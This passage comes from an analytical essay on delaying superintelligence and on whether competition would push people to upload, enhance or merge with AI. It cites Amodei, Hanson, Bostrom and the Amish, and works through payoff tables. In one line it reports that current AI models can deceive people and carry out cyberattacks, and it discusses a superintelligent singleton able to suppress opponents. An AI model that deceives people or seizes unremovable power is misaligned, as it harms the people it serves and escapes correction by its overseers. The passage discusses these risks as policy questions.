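| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The waits gain so little time because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

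In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because studying the weak models available then to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn a great deal from them in an extra year. This is a good reason to slow down now, but a 60-day wait would provide only about a sixth of that year.

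Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the last claim without arguing for it.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States couldn't wait that long alone. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. Even the year or two that Amodei wants is longer than the lead he describes, so he too needs either China's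 cooperation or a way to hold China back. He proposes trying both, through safety talks and limits on chip exports.

The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects gradual slowing altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he needs to stop the car. The comparison is persuasive if nobody can tell where the edge is. If tests can detect danger a few months ahead, slowing enough to act on the results could work, though 85 would probably still be too fast.

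### What a delay would cost

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he has a personal reason to worry about the harm of delaying AI.

Delaying superintelligence could result in very many deaths that it would have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would result in 30 million more deaths. Human extinction would kill more than 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to reduce the risk by nearly 4 points.

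These thresholds are low enough to justify a long delay for anyone who thinks the risk is 20% and that researchers would use the time well. They would be even lower if less powerful AI could produce many of the same cures during the delay, or if the lives of future generations counted. But each extra year probably reduces the risk by less than the one before, while the deaths continue. The argument therefore supports postponing superintelligence much more strongly than refusing it forever, unless people can never make it safe.

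Enforcing a halt carries risks too. Inspectors who can find every hidden data centre could also help a government watch its critics. And if a treaty stopped companies from training new models but let them keep buying chips, its collapse could allow years' worth of progress to happen suddenly. A halt would be safer if it also limited chips.

### How a delay changes the other options

A delay of a few months would not make any of the slow options available, and even a delay until 2040 would be too short for most of them. By then, a child whose parents selected her as an embryo in December 2026 would be about 13, and on Schons's optimistic schedule, researchers would have emulated a mouse brain but not a human one.

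Coexistence would benefit from a delay of even five years. Governments could use that time to spread ownership of AI companies more widely or pass laws protecting unaltered people, while they still needed those people as workers and taxpayers.

A delay until 2060 might let people choose among enhancement, uploading and living unaltered, but most people who are 70 today would die before then. Their only option would be to have their brains preserved in the hope of being revived later. The choice would be available mainly to people who are now young or not yet born.

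OpenAI's proposal would also link the limit on machines to human enhancement. In a statement quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Altman said the limits could rise "as human capabilities grow". People would then not have to catch up with machines that were already far ahead, as they would in Chalmers's version of integration. But Altman didn't specify whose capabilities would count. If a thousand enhanced people were enough to raise the limit, everyone else would face more powerful machines without being better able to control them.

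## Whether competition would force people to change

If refusal fails or a delay ends, uploading, enhancement and merging might all become available without any law requiring people to use them. But the right to decline may mean little to someone who loses their job and influence to people who accept. Supporters of merging often say that people must change or be left behind.

1. Altered people, or copies of them, will outcompete people who stay as they are.
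2. Those who lose the competition won't be able to live acceptably.
3. No institution will restrain the competition or protect the losers.
4. So anyone who wants an acceptable life will have to change.

The conclusion also needs a premise that usually goes unmentioned, which is that people who change will be able to keep up.

### What Musk, Altman and Kurzweil say

Musk gives more of the argument than Altman or Kurzweil. In a 2018 interview summarised in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that humans became much smarter than other primates and pushed them into small habitats, and he called this "one possible outcome for us". He also doubted that regulation would help, because it is "slow and linear" while the threat is exponential. Vice's *Elon Musk Announces Plan to ‘Merge’ Human Brains With AI* reports that he went further at a Neuralink event the next year, saying, "Even in a benign AI scenario,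 we will be left behind". The comparison with other primates can't support that remark, because benign machines wouldn't push people into small habitats. Musk doesn't explain why being left behind by machines that treat people well would be bad.

Elon Musk may no longer think that people need to keep up with machines. He used to warn that humanity might be only a "biological bootloader" for them, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he now thinks this could count as success if superintelligence spreads beyond Earth.

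Altman wrote in 2017 that the merge "probably cannot be stopped", yet he ended his essay by calling for worldwide coordination. If the world can coordinate well enough to guide the merge, it might also be able to protect people who don't want to take part, and Altman gives no reason to think it couldn't.

Kurzweil is confident that people with implants will outperform everyone else. But in the glossary of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he also forecasts "grandfather legislation", laws that will protect the rights of people who still think mainly with living brain cells. The argument that competition would force people to change assumes that nobody will provide such protection.

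The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) observes that advocates describe the move beyond human limits both as a contest and as fate. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because if the outcome is fated, people have nothing to decide and no reason to prepare for a contest.

### Competition among copies

Uploads are the best reason to expect altered people to outcompete unaltered ones, because employers could copy them and run them faster. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book, an upload with three years to solve a problem will always beat a human with one day. To fit three years of work into a day, the upload would have to run about a thousand times as fast as a brain.

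In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson predicts that most wages will go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. He compares their members to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. In *The Future of Inequality*, on Overcoming Bias, he adds that a few clans would dominate each occupation.

If he is right, unaltered people would be outcompeted, but so would nearly everyone who uploaded. Only one in eight million people alive today could found one of the 1,000 winning clans. An ordinary lawyer who uploaded might live longer, but she would compete with a million copies of the best lawyer available and would probably do no better than she had in her old body.

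Competition would also favour particular values. Hanson argued in 1994 that lenders would look for uploads willing to work hard for little pay, and that uploads in the most successful lineages would come to regard deletion as little worse than forgetting a party. They would rarely have children, because copying an adult is cheaper than raising a child.

Bostrom's 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution* describes two worse possibilities. In one, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to standard modules that do it better, until no conscious person is left. In the other, minds remain conscious but lose humour, love, games and art. These may have helped our ancestors show off their health and intelligence, but future minds could prove their abilities more easily, perhaps by letting others inspect them. Minds that did nothing but work would then earn more and make more copies of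 themselves. Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, but he argues that evolution's past results don't guarantee good ones in the future, because it has no built-in tendency to preserve what people value.

Hanson is more optimistic than Bostrom. He expects uploads to marry, practise religions and spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds, although they might work 12 hours a day. The two disagree partly because Hanson assumes that nobody will know how to make more than a few tweaks to an uploaded mind, while Bostrom considers what might happen once people can redesign one.

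A group can become a smaller share of the population without becoming poor. Suppose two lineages of uploads start out equal in number. One works all the time and grows by 10% a month, while the other makes time for music and grows by 8%. After ten years, the workers outnumber the musicians by about nine to one, but the musicians have multiplied about 10,000 times. The musicians would be in danger only if growth slowed and they had to outbid the workers for the hardware they ran on.

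### Racing for rank

People with living brains could face a milder version of this competition in schools and jobs. When PBS's *Ethics of Human Enhancement* reported that over 75,000 Parkinson's patients had electrodes in their brains, Kurzweil remarked that nobody was picketing. The bioethicist Christian Brugger worried that implants would soon be used to help people compete as well as to heal them, which would divide people into the enhanced and the unenhanced.

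Private tutoring in South Korea shows how strong this kind of pressure can be without any new technology. Places at the best universities are limited, so parents pay for private lessons partly because other parents do. The government banned most private tutoring in 1980, but many families evaded the ban, and the Constitutional Court struck it down in 2000. By 2024 about 80% of schoolchildren were taking private lessons.

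An example shows why people might join such a race even if it made them all worse off. Ana and Ben are equally able and want the same medical school place, which is worth 10 to each of them. Taking an enhancement means a loss of 3, counting both money and risk. If only one of them takes the enhancement, that person gets the place. Otherwise each has an even chance. The table gives Ana's expected payoff first, then Ben's.

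| | Ben stays as he is | Ben enhances |
|---|---|---|
| Ana stays as she is | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| Ana enhances | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

Ana does better by enhancing, whether or not Ben does, and the same is true of Ben. So they both enhance and get 2 each, when they could have had 5 each. Neither has gained in rank, and each is 3 worse off.

Now suppose that the enhancement also gives each of them benefits worth 4 that don't depend on rank. If both enhance, each gets 6, which is more than if neither does. Height brings almost no benefits of this kind, since nobody would see better over a crowd if everyone grew ten centimetres taller. But Ana could enjoy a better memory or a healthier old age even if everybody else had them too. Her patients, who aren't counted in the table, would also gain if she made fewer mistakes. The race for rank is therefore a good objection to enhancements that mainly help people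 win, but a poor objection to one that prevents dementia.

### Whether the losers could live well

Sterri, in *AI and the Transition Paradox*, warns that people who can't compete with AI will lose their wages and whatever meaning, mastery, belonging and status they get from work. Income from shares or taxes could replace the wages. It wouldn't automatically replace the rest, though many retired people find these things outside work.

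Hanson makes the most detailed case that unaltered humans would lose the competition, but he expects their capital to keep them comfortable. Caplan (Econlib, 2016) said that robots would dominate these humans no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders.

Supporting everyone would cost very little in a world that rich. Hanson thinks an upload economy could double every month, according to Gizmodo. If world output doubled 12 times from today's roughly $110 trillion a year, a 0.1% tax would provide about $56,000 a year for each of eight billion people. The difficulty would be keeping the payments going. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil wealth every year since 1982, but politicians decide the amount, and in 2025 it was only $1,000.

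The comfort might not last long, either. Hanson's rough guess, based on earlier eras, is that the age of uploads would last only a year or two of ordinary time. He says that instability in upload civilisation would limit how long slow minds, including humans, could expect to live. This gives people a reason to upload besides staying competitive. If a collapse came after one year, an upload running a thousand times as fast as a brain would already have lived through a thousand subjective years. But it would have to pay for that speed, and most uploads would earn little more than the cost of their hardware.

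### Who could restrain the competition

Bostrom's remedy for harmful evolution is a singleton, a world order in which a single authority, such as a world government or a superintelligence, makes the final decisions and can prevent challenges to its power. It might tax or forbid the kinds of copying that crowd out what people value. *What is a singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) says that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, but that it might solve coordination problems that independent powers can't. A bad one could be very hard to remove, because the power that let it restrain competition would also let it suppress opponents.

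Hanson agrees that strong global coordination could prevent mass copying, but he thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, which argues for merging, also objects that strict limits would require an "unprecedented degree of government surveillance and coercion".

Some competitions can be restrained without a world authority. The medical school could stop Ana and Ben from racing by choosing at random among all applicants who meet its standard. Dutch medical schools used a weighted lottery for decades. An applicant might still enhance to reach the standard, but would gain nothing by exceeding it. A country would find it much harder to keep out work done by copies abroad, because its companies would have to compete with foreign companies that used copies. The argument that competition can't be restrained is therefore much stronger for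 uploads than for school admissions.

Protecting people who opt out would require less power than restraining everyone else. Those who opt out would need land or an income, and legal exemptions from whatever the majority required.

### The Amish

The Amish have kept much modern technology out of their lives while living in one of the world's richest countries. About 421,200 of them lived in North America in June 2026, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), about 10,245 more than a year earlier. They founded 43 settlements in that year, and none dissolved. Amish families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church as young adults.

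The college says the population doubles about every 20 years, which would bring it to more than 13 million in a century. At the latest year's growth rate of 2.5%, doubling would take 28 years. So a group can refuse powerful technology and still grow much faster than its neighbours, as long as those neighbours are ordinary humans. Uploads would remove that advantage because they could multiply within weeks.

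The Amish accept some technologies and refuse others, and UnHerd calls them "among the most sophisticated users of technology on the planet" because they choose so deliberately. Many communities allow a telephone in a shed but not in the house, where it would interrupt family life. An unaltered community could similarly accept gene therapy for a fatal disease and refuse memory implants.

The Amish owe much of their independence to the state around them. In 1961 tax officials seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania who refused on religious grounds to pay Social Security tax. Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from the tax four years later. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. They also benefit from an army they don't serve in and hospitals that use technology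 they wouldn't have at home.

Gamma Interface's *You Can Always Choose the Buggy* (2026) argues that the Amish exist because modern America lets them, and that America lets them because they don't compete for anything that matters. This is mostly right, although Amish families do compete with their neighbours for farmland. They also had legal protection. When Wisconsin tried to make them conform, the Supreme Court ruled for them based on a guarantee of religious freedom. That guarantee is safer than a special favour because it protects everyone, so the majority has its own reasons to keep it.

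People who refuse brain implants only because they like their minds as they are might not get the same protection. The Court said that a philosophical and personal choice, like Thoreau's decision to live at Walden Pond, would not have been enough for an exemption.

The Amish are good evidence that people who decline powerful technology can live acceptably beside those who use it, but they are weak evidence that a superintelligence would grant similar exemptions. The Amish got their exemptions from judges and members of Congress, who are also human and live under the same constitution.

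### When a choice is free

In a 2001 essay, Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, argued for "morphological freedom", a person's right to alter her body or leave it alone. He derives it from the rights to life and liberty, because people can't pursue happiness without control over their own bodies. Others must not force a change on her or prevent one, but they don't have to pay for it. Such a right would protect uploads from de Garis's Terrans and unaltered people from a government that wanted cleverer workers.

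A right to refuse protects people less against economic pressure than against physical force. Suppose every law firm in a city starts to require memory implants. A paralegal could refuse one, but she would lose her career. In *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), the philosopher Serena Olsaretti argues that a choice isn't voluntary if someone makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. Musk promised in 2019 that merging with AI would be "not a mandatory thing". But if people can't live acceptably without merging, many who merge won't have done so voluntarily by Olsaretti's standard.

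A critic could reply that a cancer patient may have no acceptable alternative to surgery, yet her consent is valid. The paralegal's consent to surgery might also be valid. But nobody decided what options the cancer would leave the patient, whereas employers and lawmakers decide how people without implants can earn a living. A secure income would let the paralegal refuse the implant without losing her home, though it wouldn't save her career.

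Unequal access makes this problem harder to fix. A right to an implant doesn't help people who can't afford one. But if implants became cheap, people who didn't want them would face more pressure to get them. Similarly, some car parks now accept payment only through an app, which they couldn't do when few people owned smartphones.

People might also merge with AI without making a clear decision. Musk said the change would be slow and that "people will see it coming". Altman thought "gradual processes are hard to notice", and admitted that he had been getting "extremely addicted to the internet" before he made a real effort to stop.

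### Steps that nobody can undo

Uploading by destructive scan is irreversible, unlike putting on a headband, so people have a reason to delay it if they would learn something by waiting.

A healthy woman might value her present life at 50. She thinks there is a 60% chance that uploads stay sane, which would make uploading worth 100, and a 40% chance that they go mad, which would make it worth 0. If she waits, she will lose 5 but learn from other people's uploads which is true.

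| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never upload | 50 |
| Upload now | 0.6 × 100 = 60 |
| Wait, and upload only if others stay sane | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 − 5 = 75 |

Waiting is better than uploading now, which is better than never uploading. If she could return to her old brain with a loss of 2, uploading now would be worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 48, or about 79, and she would have no reason to wait.

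How long she would have to wait depends on how fast other uploads run. Hanson suggested that uploads might go mad after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would live through a thousand years in one calendar year, but at five times human speed, which may be close to the limit for early uploads, that would take two centuries. However long she waited, she couldn't learn from uploads whether the original people had survived, because every upload would probably insist that it was the same person.

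Some people have less reason to wait. Vance points out that Arbaugh's implant was the worst Neuralink would ever make, because it was the first. But Arbaugh had spent eight years unable to use his hands, and a better model might have been years away. According to Torres, Altman has signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies. By then he would have little to lose from an irreversible step.

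Competition could put even healthy people at a disadvantage if they wait to upload. Hanson warned that copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every job, because they would have more experience than latecomers and a proven record. He concluded that delaying the technology would increase inequality. In the example, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the loss from it exceeds 20. But most of that loss would fall on the few people whose copies could have won those jobs. An ordinary lawyer would lose to copies of a better lawyer whenever she uploaded, so she would lose little by waiting.
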